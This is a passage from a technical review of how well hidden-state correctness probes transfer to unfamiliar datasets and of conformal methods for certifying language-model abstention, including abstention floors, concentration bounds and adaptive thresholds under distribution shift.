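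Choosing the solution with the highest probe score sometimes made the answers worse, even before any threshold was applied. With Qwen3-4B, the chosen solution's accuracy was highest with two candidates and about three percentage points lower with 32. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had found the same pattern with reward models, where optimising too hard against an imperfect score, including by picking the highest-scoring of many samples, eventually harms the real goal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the point where a higher score strictly means a lower true reward.

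A probe may also pick correct answers by using cues that are available without hidden states. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four candidate answers to each question. On 39 questions with both correct and incorrect candidates, it picked a correct one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only features such as length and whether the answer had a final line picked a correct one 35 times. When every candidate had a readable final answer, the probe was correct on 27 of 32 questions and the selector on 24, a difference too small to show which is better.

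An operator can validly combine choosing among solutions with abstaining. In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) show how to restore a conformal guarantee for cases selected using the data, by calibrating only on the calibration cases that would have been selected in the same way. Here, the operator can draw 32 solutions to each calibration problem, keep the one with the highest score and grade only that one. This requires no extra labels, but the model has to write 32 times as many solutions.

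With this correction, the average answer rate at 32 solutions was 0.5% or less in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rose from 9% to 22%. Choosing by that probe had reduced the model's error rate from about 20% to 12%, already below the 16% target.

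## Probes tested on data unlike their training data

Balaji's scores, fitted to school maths, ranked answers to other tasks poorly. Researchers disagree about how common this is. Some report probes that keep working on new datasets, while others report probes that do no better than chance. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, reviewed probing papers from 2024 onwards and found no two that used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. Almost half did not compare probes with a strong baseline based on token probabilities. The researchers therefore built a shared test, ProbeDrift, and trained more than 2,000 probes with it.

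### Five distances from the training data

Every probe in the main comparison learns from 1,800 graded answers, and only the source of those answers changes. For a test on TriviaQA, the five sources are:

- TriviaQA itself
- nine other datasets, with 200 answers from each
- MedQuAD, a single dataset of medical questions
- three datasets of summaries, with 600 from each
- SamSum, a single dataset of summarised chats

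Three of the test datasets have short answers, averaging two words, and three have longer ones, averaging about 38. Stacey and colleagues grade each answer from 0 to 1 using AlignScore, a small language model that estimates whether the answer agrees with the reference answer.

AUROC needs answers that are either right or wrong, so they use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. It imagines withholding answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average correctness of those that remain. Let A be the mean of that average over the whole process. Then

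PRR = (A for the score − A for a random order) / (A for a perfect order − A for a random order)

Suppose a score ranks four answers, from most to least confident, as right, wrong, right, wrong. If the least confident answers are removed one at a time, the share of the remaining answers that is right is 1/2 with four left, 2/3 with three, 1/2 with two and 1 with one. A is the average of these shares, 0.667. A random order gives 0.5 on average and a perfect order gives 0.792, so the PRR is (0.667 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5), or 0.57. The AUROC of the same ranking is 0.75. A PRR of 0 is chance, and a negative one is worse than chance.

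The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes in the first two rows use Azaria and Mitchell's design and take the average hidden state over the answer as input. The fourth row shows Vazhentsev and colleagues' trained score, which combines distances between hidden states with sequence probability.

| Score | Same dataset | Test dataset left out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
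|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short answers** | | | | | |
| Middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Last-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention-based probe | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Distances and sequence probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| **Long answers** | | | | | |
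| Middle-layer probe | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Sequence probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Sequence probability needs no training, so its ranking can't depend on the training data. On short answers with Llama, the middle-layer probe beats it by 0.06 on familiar data but trails it by 0.11 when the test dataset is left out of the training mix. With Gemma-2-9B, the same probe trails even on familiar data, scoring 0.58 to sequence probability's 0.64. Across both models and all four unfamiliar settings, only one trained method beat sequence probability on short answers, a hybrid that scored 0.59 with Llama when the test dataset was left out.

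On long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but Stacey and colleagues found no better alternative. Sequence probability was at chance throughout, and the other untrained scores they tried, including semantic entropy, also did poorly.

The five settings don't rank neatly by how much the training data differ from the test data. On short answers, training on MedQuAD hurt the middle-layer probe more than training on summaries did, even though MedQuAD is a question-answering dataset. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that subject, answer length and difficulty all vary between their settings. The table's results also come from a single random seed and may slightly overstate the probe's performance. On three of the datasets, the average over five seeds was 0.31 with the test dataset left out of training, compared with 0.36 for the single seed, and 0.22 after training on another task,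 compared with 0.30.

### Choices that matter only on unfamiliar data

Some design choices make little difference unless the test data differ from the training data. The next table gives average PRRs for both models on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with long answers.

| Hidden state that the probe reads | Same dataset | Test dataset left out | Several datasets, other task |
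|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Middle layer, last answer token | 0.57 | about 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Middle layer, last prompt token | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Last layer, average over the answer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |

Testing only on familiar data gives a developer no reason to prefer the first row to the second, but the first keeps far more of its ranking ability on another task. Probes that predict correctness from the question alone use the position in the third row. More training data didn't help much. With four times as many examples, the score of the middle-layer probe for Llama rose from 0.30 to 0.32 on another task.

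The type of classifier mattered less than its input in these tests, except that linear probes fitted with an exact formula transferred worse than the same probes trained step by step. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) also treat the input as more important in *From Signals to Transfer*, which compares 19 kinds of input on seven benchmarks. Raw hidden states and attention patterns were among the best inputs on questions like the training data, but lost much of their lead on different questions. Performance fell less with compressed inputs, such as the ten highest token probabilities or a summary of how widely the hidden states are spread. Larger classifiers generally transferred worse than linear ones, perhaps because they had learned more of each dataset's quirks.

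The choice of grader for the answers may matter most. Stacey and colleagues retrained the middle-layer probe for Llama on grades from GPT-5 and tested it on PubMedQA with both kinds of grade.

| Grades in training | Grades in testing | Same dataset | Test dataset left out | Several datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
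| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

With GPT-5 in both roles, the probe is well above chance even when trained only on summaries, so the near-total collapse on long answers is partly due to AlignScore. AlignScore gave low scores to PubMedQA answers that were only "yes" or "no", which suggests that its grades partly reflect style. In a small check on XSum, another of the long-answer datasets, GPT-5's preferences matched a human's somewhat better than AlignScore's did, but the difference is uncertain because the check used only 50 pairs of answers. On short answers, both agreed well with the human, so those results are more reliable. Srey and colleagues also got their best probes from a language model's grades.

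### Falling back on sequence probability

If a probe is better on familiar questions and sequence probability is better elsewhere, a system could use each where it works. Stacey and colleagues call their version Hybrid Back-Off. It measures the Mahalanobis distance of each new question from the training data and finds where that distance ranks among those of the training examples. If r is the rank and N is the number of training examples, then R = r/(N + 1), and

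weight on sequence probability = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise

The probe gets the weight not given to sequence probability. The method converts each uncertainty score to a rank between 0 and 1 before combining them. If a question is farther out than 20% of the training examples, sequence probability gets a weight of 0.7 and the probe 0.3. An answer whose uncertainty ranks at 0.4 by sequence probability and 0.9 by the probe then has a combined uncertainty of 0.28 + 0.27, or 0.55. The method ignores the probe for any question farther out than half of the training examples.

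On short answers with Llama, Hybrid Back-Off scored 0.66 on familiar data, better than either of its parts, and 0.61 when the test dataset was left out of training. In the other three settings it used only sequence probability, so it scored the same 0.57. With Gemma it scored 0.61 in the left-out setting, below the 0.64 of sequence probability alone. The method thus protects an operator from a bad probe but does not improve the probe. It does harm on long answers, where mixing in a score no better than chance reduced the Llama probe's score on familiar data from 0.32 to 0.20.

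The published version also ranks uncertainties across the whole test set, while a live system receives one question at a time. A guarantee requires the score to stay fixed, so an operator would have to rank each answer's uncertainty against a fixed reference set instead.

### A different direction for each dataset

When a probe fails on new data, the evidence suggests that the hidden states still contain information about correctness, but in a different direction from the one the probe learned. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still did well when trained and tested on the same dataset, including datasets where probes trained on other data had failed.

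In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each of eight models ready-made correct and incorrect answers and recorded the hidden state at the last token. A probe trained on TruthfulQA ranked answers well on that dataset, but was often close to chance on three others (SciQ, CommonsenseQA and the fact-checking set FEVER). They then trained probes on three datasets at once and tested them on a fourth. The table gives AUROCs for four of the eight models.

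| Model | TruthfulQA, trained on TruthfulQA | Other datasets, trained on TruthfulQA | Other datasets, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

A simplified example shows how a probe can fail on a new dataset. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries. In the first dataset, correct answers average (1, 0) and wrong ones (−1, 0), so a probe learns to use the first entry. In the second dataset, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first entry is useless there, so the probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones no better than chance, although a new probe trained on the second dataset would work well. If the second dataset's averages were instead (−0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1), the old probe would do worse than chance. A probe trained on both original datasets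 uses both entries, so it works on each of them and on a third dataset whose direction from wrong to correct answers lies between theirs.

The TruthfulQA probes did worse than chance on HaluEval, a dataset of real and invented answers. Their AUROCs were 0.18 to 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions learned from the two datasets were nearly at right angles. The gap in AUROC is stronger evidence that the probes detect different things than the angle is, because in a space with thousands of dimensions two quite different directions can both separate the same answers.

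Joint training is a partial remedy. It barely helped the GPT-2 models, but these were both the smallest models and the only ones without instruction tuning, so we can't tell whether size or the lack of tuning was responsible. Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of the averages in the table. TruthfulQA may be an unusually poor dataset to learn from because of its popular misconceptions. Stacey and colleagues also used joint training, on nine datasets, in their left-out setting, but Llama's middle-layer probe still lost about a quarter of its PRR on short answers.

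Probes also compare less favourably with output-based scores than the table suggests. When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2 7B whether each answer was true, the probability it assigned to "true" had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on the same three datasets. These are slightly higher than the jointly trained probe's AUROCs, and the method needs no training. A probe had a large advantage only on TruthfulQA.

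### Where probes do transfer

The most encouraging results come from mathematics. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on models that write long chains of reasoning. These models often reach several intermediate answers before the final one, and the probe uses the hidden state at each answer to estimate whether that answer is right. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason on examples from DeepSeek-R1. AIME is a hard mathematics competition and KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the calibration error, which is the average gap between the probe's predicted probabilities and the share of answers that are right.

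| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

GSM8K and MATH are practically interchangeable as training data. Probes trained on mathematics score low on the logic puzzles, but even the probe trained on the puzzles reaches only 0.67. The MATH probe keeps about three quarters of that probe's advantage over chance. The AIME scores are less certain because the test set has only 30 problems.

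In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a probe to stop a solution partway through. At every token, the probe estimates the probability that the final answer will be right, and the system abstains as soon as the estimate drops below a threshold. They trained probes on GSM8K and tested them on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and then did the reverse. OlympiadBench is much harder; Phi-3, one of their two models, solves 16% of it and 87% of GSM8K. Each probe nevertheless did almost as well on the other dataset as a probe trained on that dataset. Evidently, a probe can still rank solutions by their chance of being right after a large change in difficulty, when the subject and the style of answer stay the same.

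Results on factual questions are more mixed. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) suspected that probes fail because they learn shortcuts, such as the length of an answer. They therefore appended "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Any answer, right or wrong, is then as likely to be followed by the correct word as by the incorrect one, so its length alone doesn't help the probe predict this. They trained only on TriviaQA and tested on HaluEval and on PopQA, which contains questions about obscure people and things. Each table cell gives the AUROC of a conventional probe, then that of the new one.

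| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.54, 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.64, 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.62, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.57 |

The new probes did better in five of the six unfamiliar cases, but the cause is uncertain. They also read a different token, the appended word instead of the end of the answer. And because they are nonlinear, they can still use the shortcut. If short answers are more often right, they can learn to expect "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones. Bhandari and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test for it.

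Bhandari and colleagues' nonlinear probes also transferred better than their linear ones in five of six cases, the opposite of what Srey and colleagues found. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Bhandari and colleagues had at least 643,000 training pairs per model, sampled from 20,000 questions, and a larger classifier is less able to memorise quirks of its training data when it sees that many examples.

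Both probes that Bhandari and colleagues compared beat chance on HaluEval, where Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probes had ranked answers backwards. Bhandari and colleagues gave the model only the question and judged its own answer, while Cho and colleagues used ready-made answers with a supporting passage. The models and training data also differed, but the comparison suggests that the reversal had more to do with the format than with the facts in HaluEval.

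How well a probe transfers to new data also depends on the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes on the hidden state just before the answer and transferred them between PopQA, TriviaQA and a new set of 784 questions. Llama 3.2 3B's probe beat always guessing the more common outcome by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on and by 15.2 points on the others. For Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B, the transferred probes did worse on average than this baseline. Kazei tentatively suggests that the difference arises because Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions they tend to get wrong, whereas the published reports on the other two models describe no such step. Three models, each from a different family, are too few to show whether this is the reason.

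Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies compare their probes with. These four positive studies compare a transferred probe with chance, other probes or a few other methods, and none tests sequence probability on the new dataset. By that standard, Stacey and colleagues' score of 0.46 with the test dataset left out of training would also count as a success. It looks like a failure only when compared with the 0.57 that sequence probability achieves without any training.

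Srey and colleagues trained probes on short benchmark questions and tested them on individual claims in long texts about 500 people, places and works. They compared the probes with scores that need no training, some of which are computed from five sampled answers. Without any labels from the new texts, the best probes did about as well as the best untrained scores. Probes were among the strongest methods for Qwen, while untrained scores were often as good or better for Gemma and Llama. On some subjects, several scores were close to chance.

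### A wrong threshold and a lost ranking

A change of data can harm an abstaining system in two ways. The probe may still score right answers above wrong ones, but the same score may now correspond to a higher error rate, so too many wrong answers pass the old threshold. Or the scores may no longer separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

Suppose an operator wants a selective error of at most 10% and calibrates on familiar questions. The table, which ignores sampling noise, shows how many of the 250 answers in each score band are wrong.

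| Score | Familiar questions | New dataset A | New dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 10 wrong | 20 wrong | 100 wrong |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 40 wrong | 80 wrong | 100 wrong |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 75 wrong | 130 wrong | 100 wrong |
| Below 0.7 | 115 wrong | 170 wrong | 100 wrong |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

On familiar questions, a threshold of 0.8 lets through 500 answers, 50 of them wrong, for a selective error of 10%. The model is wrong 40% of the time on both new datasets. On dataset A, the same threshold gives a selective error of 20%, even though the probe ranks answers as well as before. The operator uses new labels to reset the threshold to 0.9, which lowers selective error to 8%, but the system then answers 25% of questions instead of 50%.

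On dataset B, the old threshold gives a selective error of 40%. New labels reveal the problem, but moving the threshold can't fix it because every score band contains the same share of errors. A valid recalibration would almost always make the system abstain on everything. Recalibration therefore replaces a safety problem with a loss of usefulness when the score no longer ranks answers by their risk of error. Real cases usually lie between A and B, where the recalibrated system answers some questions, but fewer than it could with a better score.

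One of Zhang and colleagues' results is close to A. On AIME, a probe trained on logic puzzles had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on earlier AIME problems. Its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the AIME-trained probe. An operator who relied on its probabilities without recalibrating them would set a badly wrong threshold, but one who recalibrated them could use it as effectively as the AIME-trained probe.

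PRR, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the answers, so the losses that Stacey and colleagues measured are losses in ranking, and changing the threshold would not recover them. Sequence probability's constant PRR of 0.57 also doesn't mean that the same threshold will work on every dataset. Typical answer lengths and wording vary between datasets, so resetting the threshold may require new labels even when ranking the answers doesn't.

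Kazei measured how often the probe's yes-or-no prediction is right, which depends on both the probe's ranking and the cut-off carried over from the old dataset. Part of Gemma's sharp drop in accuracy could therefore be repaired by choosing a new cut-off. Bhandari and colleagues' AUROC of 0.65 for the same model on PopQA is consistent with this, though their probe read a different token and had far more training data.

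An operator can make a rough diagnosis with a small labelled sample from the new dataset. If the AUROC is still high, the probe needs only a new threshold. If it is near 0.5, the labels are better used to train a new probe, which raised the AUROC to 0.99 on HaluEval. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 graded answers were often enough to train a useful probe for a given benchmark. The operator can't reuse those answers to set the threshold, so 300 new labels would have to be divided between training the probe and setting the threshold.

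## How much a model must abstain, and what a new dataset does to the guarantee

When a score can't rank answers on a new dataset, valid recalibration makes the system abstain on nearly everything. Even a perfect score requires some abstention. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), Kotte calculates this minimum, then tests how close real scores come to it and whether thresholds still hold on a different dataset.

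The tests used six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets, and six scores taken from the models' outputs. Each combination of model, dataset, score and target (5%, 10%, 15% or 20%) is a configuration, and there are 716. Despite the title, the guarantee is a certificate on selective error with δ = 0.10, not a limit on expected joint error. For tasks that give partial credit, "error" means the average loss, between 0 and 1.

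### The abstention floor

Let C be the answer rate, R the selective error, and W the share of withheld answers that are wrong. Every wrong answer is either given or withheld, so the base error is

μ = C × R + (1 − C) × W

A rule that meets the target has R ≤ α, and W can't be more than 1. Therefore μ ≤ Cα + (1 − C), which rearranges to

1 − C ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

On TriviaQA, five of the models had an average base error of 0.441. To reduce selective error, the share of given answers that are wrong, to 10%, a system with that base error must abstain on at least (0.441 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 37.9%, of questions. For example, if a perfect score identified all 559 right answers among 1,000 questions, the system could give those and 62 wrong ones before selective error reached 10%. It would abstain on the other 379.

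The derivation uses no property of the score, so the floor applies to probes and token probabilities alike. It would apply even to a rule that identified every wrong answer. Only a more accurate model can lower it. For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the floor at a 10% target falls from 50% with 3 billion parameters to 19% with 72 billion.

The table gives the floor for each dataset at a 10% target and the AUROC of agreement among ten sampled answers. Agreement was the best score on every dataset except the last.

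| Dataset | Task | Base error | Floor | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | Finding names in news | 36% | 28% | 0.71 |
| Few-NERD | Finding names in Wikipedia | 54% | 49% | 0.72 |
| WNUT-17 | Finding names in social media | 48% | 42% | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 44% | 38% | 0.82 |
| NQ Open | Search queries | 80% | 78% | 0.81 |
| MMLU, sciences | Multiple choice | 52% | 46% | 0.60 |
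| MMLU, humanities | Multiple choice | 33% | 26% | 0.67 |
| JSON-Extract | Filling in structured records | 3% | 0% | 0.73 |

### Abstention above the floor

How far a system must go beyond the floor depends on W. If selective error is exactly at the target, the first equation gives an abstention rate of (μ − α)/(W − α). For TriviaQA at a 10% target:

| Withheld answers that are wrong (W) | Abstention needed |
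|---|---|
| 100% | 38% |
| 80% | 49% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 44% (no better than random) | 100% |

A probe that ranks answers better than agreement does would raise W and so let the system answer more questions, but never more than 62%. Partial credit, like a poor ranking, means the system has to withhold more answers, because withholding a list of names that is half right removes only half an error.

Kotte's results for TriviaQA at a 20% target show how large the gap can be. The floors for Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters are about 44%, 31% and 18%, but with the best score for each, the models abstained on 64%, 49% and 27% of questions. Part of the gap comes from the certificate's safety margin, since only 16% to 18% of the answers given were wrong. These rates are only a rough guide, because Kotte has since corrected how the procedure searches for thresholds.

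Combining the scores in a logistic regression hardly helped. AUROC rose by 0.004 on average, and the combined score was never certified where every individual score had failed. But this test used only half the usual calibration data, and all the scores came from model outputs, so it doesn't show whether adding a probe would help.

### Three bounds compared

A certificate needs an upper limit on the true error rate of the m answers above a threshold. Kotte compared three ways to get one.

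Hoeffding's bound adds √(ln(2/δ)/2m) to the observed error rate, whatever that rate is. Bernstein's bound uses the variance σ² of the observed losses and adds

√(2σ² ln(2/δ)/m) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1))

The first term of Bernstein's bound is small when nearly all answers are right, because the variance is then low, but the second term doesn't depend on the variance. With 200 answers and δ = 0.10, Hoeffding's bound adds 8.7 percentage points whatever the error rate. Bernstein's adds 5.9 points if 2% of the answers are wrong and 11 points if 25% are wrong.

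The third method treats calibration as a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the error rate is below α. Before seeing whether the next answer is right, the gambler chooses a stake κ between 0 and 0.5. A right answer multiplies the money by 1 + κα, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 1 − κ(1 − α). If the true error rate is α or higher, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. At δ = 0.10, a gambler who reaches 10 units therefore has good evidence that the threshold is safe.

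| Bound | Error-free answers needed at a 10% target | Certificates, JSON-Extract (88 configurations) | Certificates, other datasets (628 configurations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 150 | 47 | 4 |
| Bernstein | 71 | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 49 | 72 | 8 |

Overall, 7% to 11% of configurations earned a certificate, but about nine in ten of those certificates were for JSON-Extract. The models' average error on that dataset was only 3%, so in most of the certified cases the model would have met the target without abstaining. On the other seven datasets, no configuration earned a certificate at a target of 5% or 10%.

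The floor, which Kotte blames for this, can't be the whole explanation, because even on NQ Open it would let the model answer up to 22% of questions. The search for a threshold probably contributed. It uses fixed-sequence testing and starts at the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 calibration answers. With a 10% target, none of the three bounds can certify a threshold that accepts only 20 answers, so a search that begins there stops immediately. Balaji's FS-floor avoids this problem. The bounds are also loose when answers are simply right or wrong, a case where the exact binomial test needs only 22 error-free answers. A tighter bound that Kotte tried in an appendix certified 94 configurations, compared with 80 for betting.

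At looser targets, observed error rates and variances are higher, and Hoeffding's bound starts to certify more than Bernstein's. With a 30% target, Hoeffding's bound certified 42 of 179 combinations of model, dataset and score, the betting bound certified 41, and Bernstein's certified 35. At every target Kotte tried, the betting bound certified every combination that Bernstein's did, and its advantage was largest when there were few labels.

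On new questions from the same dataset, test error exceeded the target for only one of 409 betting certificates over five random splits.

### A fixed threshold on a new dataset

Kotte then applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, with a 10% target. The transfers were from news to social media and to Wikipedia for finding names, and from TriviaQA to NQ Open for answering questions. Across 16 combinations of model and transfer, the fixed threshold missed the target in 14, and in the other two the system abstained on nearly everything.

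The results for TriviaQA to NQ Open are typical. The last two columns are for adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting the threshold during use.

| Model | Base error on NQ Open | Floor | Wrong among answers, fixed | Wrong among answers, adaptive | Abstained, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 82% | 56% | 77% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 79% | 52% | 79% | 17% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 77% | 39% | 34% | 91% |
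| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 72% | 44% | 73% | 8% |

With the fixed threshold, a smaller share of the model's answers were wrong than if it had answered every question, so the scores still helped separate right answers from wrong ones on the new dataset. But the error rates were about four to six times the target.

This is weaker evidence against certificates than it seems, because most of the thresholds that Kotte transferred were probably never certified. In the main tests, no configuration for finding names or answering questions was certified at 10%, even on familiar data.

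### Why the adaptive rule controls joint error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the adaptive method for prediction sets. After a set misses the correct answer, the next sets become larger, and after each success they become slightly smaller. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended the rule to other losses. For an abstention threshold λ it becomes

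new λ = old λ + γ(ℓ − α)

Here γ is the step size, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, each wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009, and each right answer or abstention lowers it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one question in ten gets a wrong answer.

Adding up the changes over T questions gives

wrong answers / T = α + (last λ − first λ) / (γT)

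If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't rise much above 1, because once it passes 1 the system abstains on every question and the threshold falls again. Joint error therefore exceeds α by at most about 1/(γT), which is one percentage point after 10,000 questions. This bound holds for any sequence of questions, even one chosen by an adversary, so the questions need not be exchangeable.

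But joint error is the share of wrong answers among all questions, including those the system declined. An abstention lowers the threshold by as much as a right answer does, so a run of abstentions allows more errors later. Suppose the model is wrong on 80% of a new dataset and the score can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The rule settles at answering one question in eight. Joint error is then 0.125 × 80%, or 10%, which meets the guarantee even though 80% of the answers given are wrong.

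### Results for adaptive conformal inference

In Kotte's tests, the adaptive rule also exceeded the target selective error in 14 of 16 transfers, at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. But these results are weak evidence about adaptive conformal inference, because the rule is printed in the paper with its sign reversed, as γ(α − ℓ). With that sign, a wrong answer lowers the threshold and lets more answers through.

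The experiments appear to have used this reversed rule. Qwen2.5-7B answered 83% of NQ Open questions and got 79% of those wrong, so its joint error, the share of all questions it answered wrongly, was about 66%. Under the correct rule, joint error can't exceed about 13% on 3,610 questions with a step size of 0.01. Larger steps also led to more violations of the limit on joint error, although they should tighten control.

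The correct rule would still fail to limit selective error on such transfers. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) supports this with a separate test, which rearranged medical and maths questions into 16 unfavourable orders and ran each ten times. With adaptive conformal inference, selective error exceeded the limit in 15 of the 16 orders and 135 of the 160 runs.

Kotte reports much better results under gradual change. One test calibrated on the first part of each dataset and tested on the rest, so that topics drifted. The fixed threshold violated the target in 15 of 25 configurations, and the adaptive threshold violated it in one. Another test made high-error inputs up to three times as common. Violations rose from 8% to 56% of configurations with the fixed threshold but stayed below 12% with the adaptive one. Both results come from the earlier run, and the reversed sign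 makes it unclear which rule produced them.

Gibbs and Candès give clearer evidence that adaptation can handle gradual change, although their evidence concerns set coverage. They predicted the daily volatility of share prices with a 90% coverage target. Under a fixed rule, coverage over two-year windows strayed far from 90%, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, but under the adaptive rule it stayed within the range expected by chance. They show results for the four of 12 shares on which the fixed rule clearly failed, and report that the adaptive rule did well on all 12.

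### Labels for withheld answers

In the share price example, the correct value becomes known whatever the system predicted, but an abstaining system usually gets feedback only on the answers it gives. That feedback is enough to test the current threshold and stricter ones, but it gives no information about the extra answers a looser threshold would let through. A system that starts by abstaining on everything in a new dataset therefore never gets feedback. To learn whether its answers are good enough, it has to give some without evidence that they are.

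Kotte makes a stronger claim, that when the data can change arbitrarily, no rule with this kind of feedback can both give answers and guarantee that selective error stays within the target at every moment. In the proof, an adversary makes the first answer wrong, so selective error is immediately 100%. But this argument doesn't depend on the missing labels. An adversary could do the same to a system that sees every label, because the system must still decide whether to answer before it learns whether its answer is right.

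A weaker guarantee is possible when the system gets feedback only on the answers it gives. The method in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* brings selective error towards the target in the long run, as long as the system keeps answering a reasonable share of questions, but this can take a long time. With a 10% target, GPT-5.4's selective error after 60,000 questions was 7.0% when a fifth of them came from Natural Questions, the harder of two datasets, and 13.8% when four fifths did.

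### The full-feedback monitor

Kotte's alternative is a monitor that receives feedback after each question on whether the model's answer was right, even if the system withheld that answer. For every candidate threshold, the monitor tracks the error rate of the answers that would have passed and computes an upper limit on their average risk so far. The limit is anytime-valid: with probability 1 − δ, it holds at every moment, not just at one chosen in advance. The system uses the loosest threshold whose limit is within the target, and abstains if no threshold qualifies.

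The monitor broke the 10% target on 0 of the 16 transfers because it never certified a threshold and so abstained on every question. The floors on abstention were between 33% and 83%, so a perfect score would have allowed some answers in every transfer, although Kotte explains the result by calling the transfers infeasible. The monitor allowed no answers because the scores ranked them too poorly or its limit was too loose.

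The limit is demanding, since by Kotte's formula a single threshold at a 10% target needs 212 error-free answers to pass, compared with 22 for one binomial test on a fixed calibration set. On JSON-Extract with Qwen2.5-14B, the monitor withheld 212 of the 600 answers and gave the other 388, none of them wrong. The model made almost no errors on this task, so abstention wasn't needed. The test of Ministral 8B on a shift from news to social media, with a 40% target, was more useful. Answering everything would have missed the target. The monitor met it by abstaining on 44% of inputs, although the minimum needed was about 6%.

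The limit applies to the average error rate since the start, so the monitor reacts slowly to a sudden change. After 1,000 answers with 20 errors, a monitor with one threshold and a 10% target would let through 40 wrong answers in a row before it stopped.

Khosravi and Huo built a similar monitor using bets, with agreement among five samples as the score. It never broke the limit in their 160 unfavourable runs, but it gave no answers in nine of the 16 orders. On eight benchmarks without such reordering, it answered between 29% and 72% of questions, again without breaking the limit. Their proof assumes that a safe threshold doesn't become unsafe without warning, and it allows selective error to exceed the target by a margin that shrinks as the system gives more answers.

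Both monitors need grades for the withheld answers. An operator who could grade answers instantly would withhold only the wrong ones, so a monitor is useful mainly when grades arrive later. Khosravi and Huo show that grading a random sample of answers also preserves the guarantee. If the operator grades one answer in ten, a threshold may take up to ten times as long to pass.

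## Methods for keeping a guarantee when the data change

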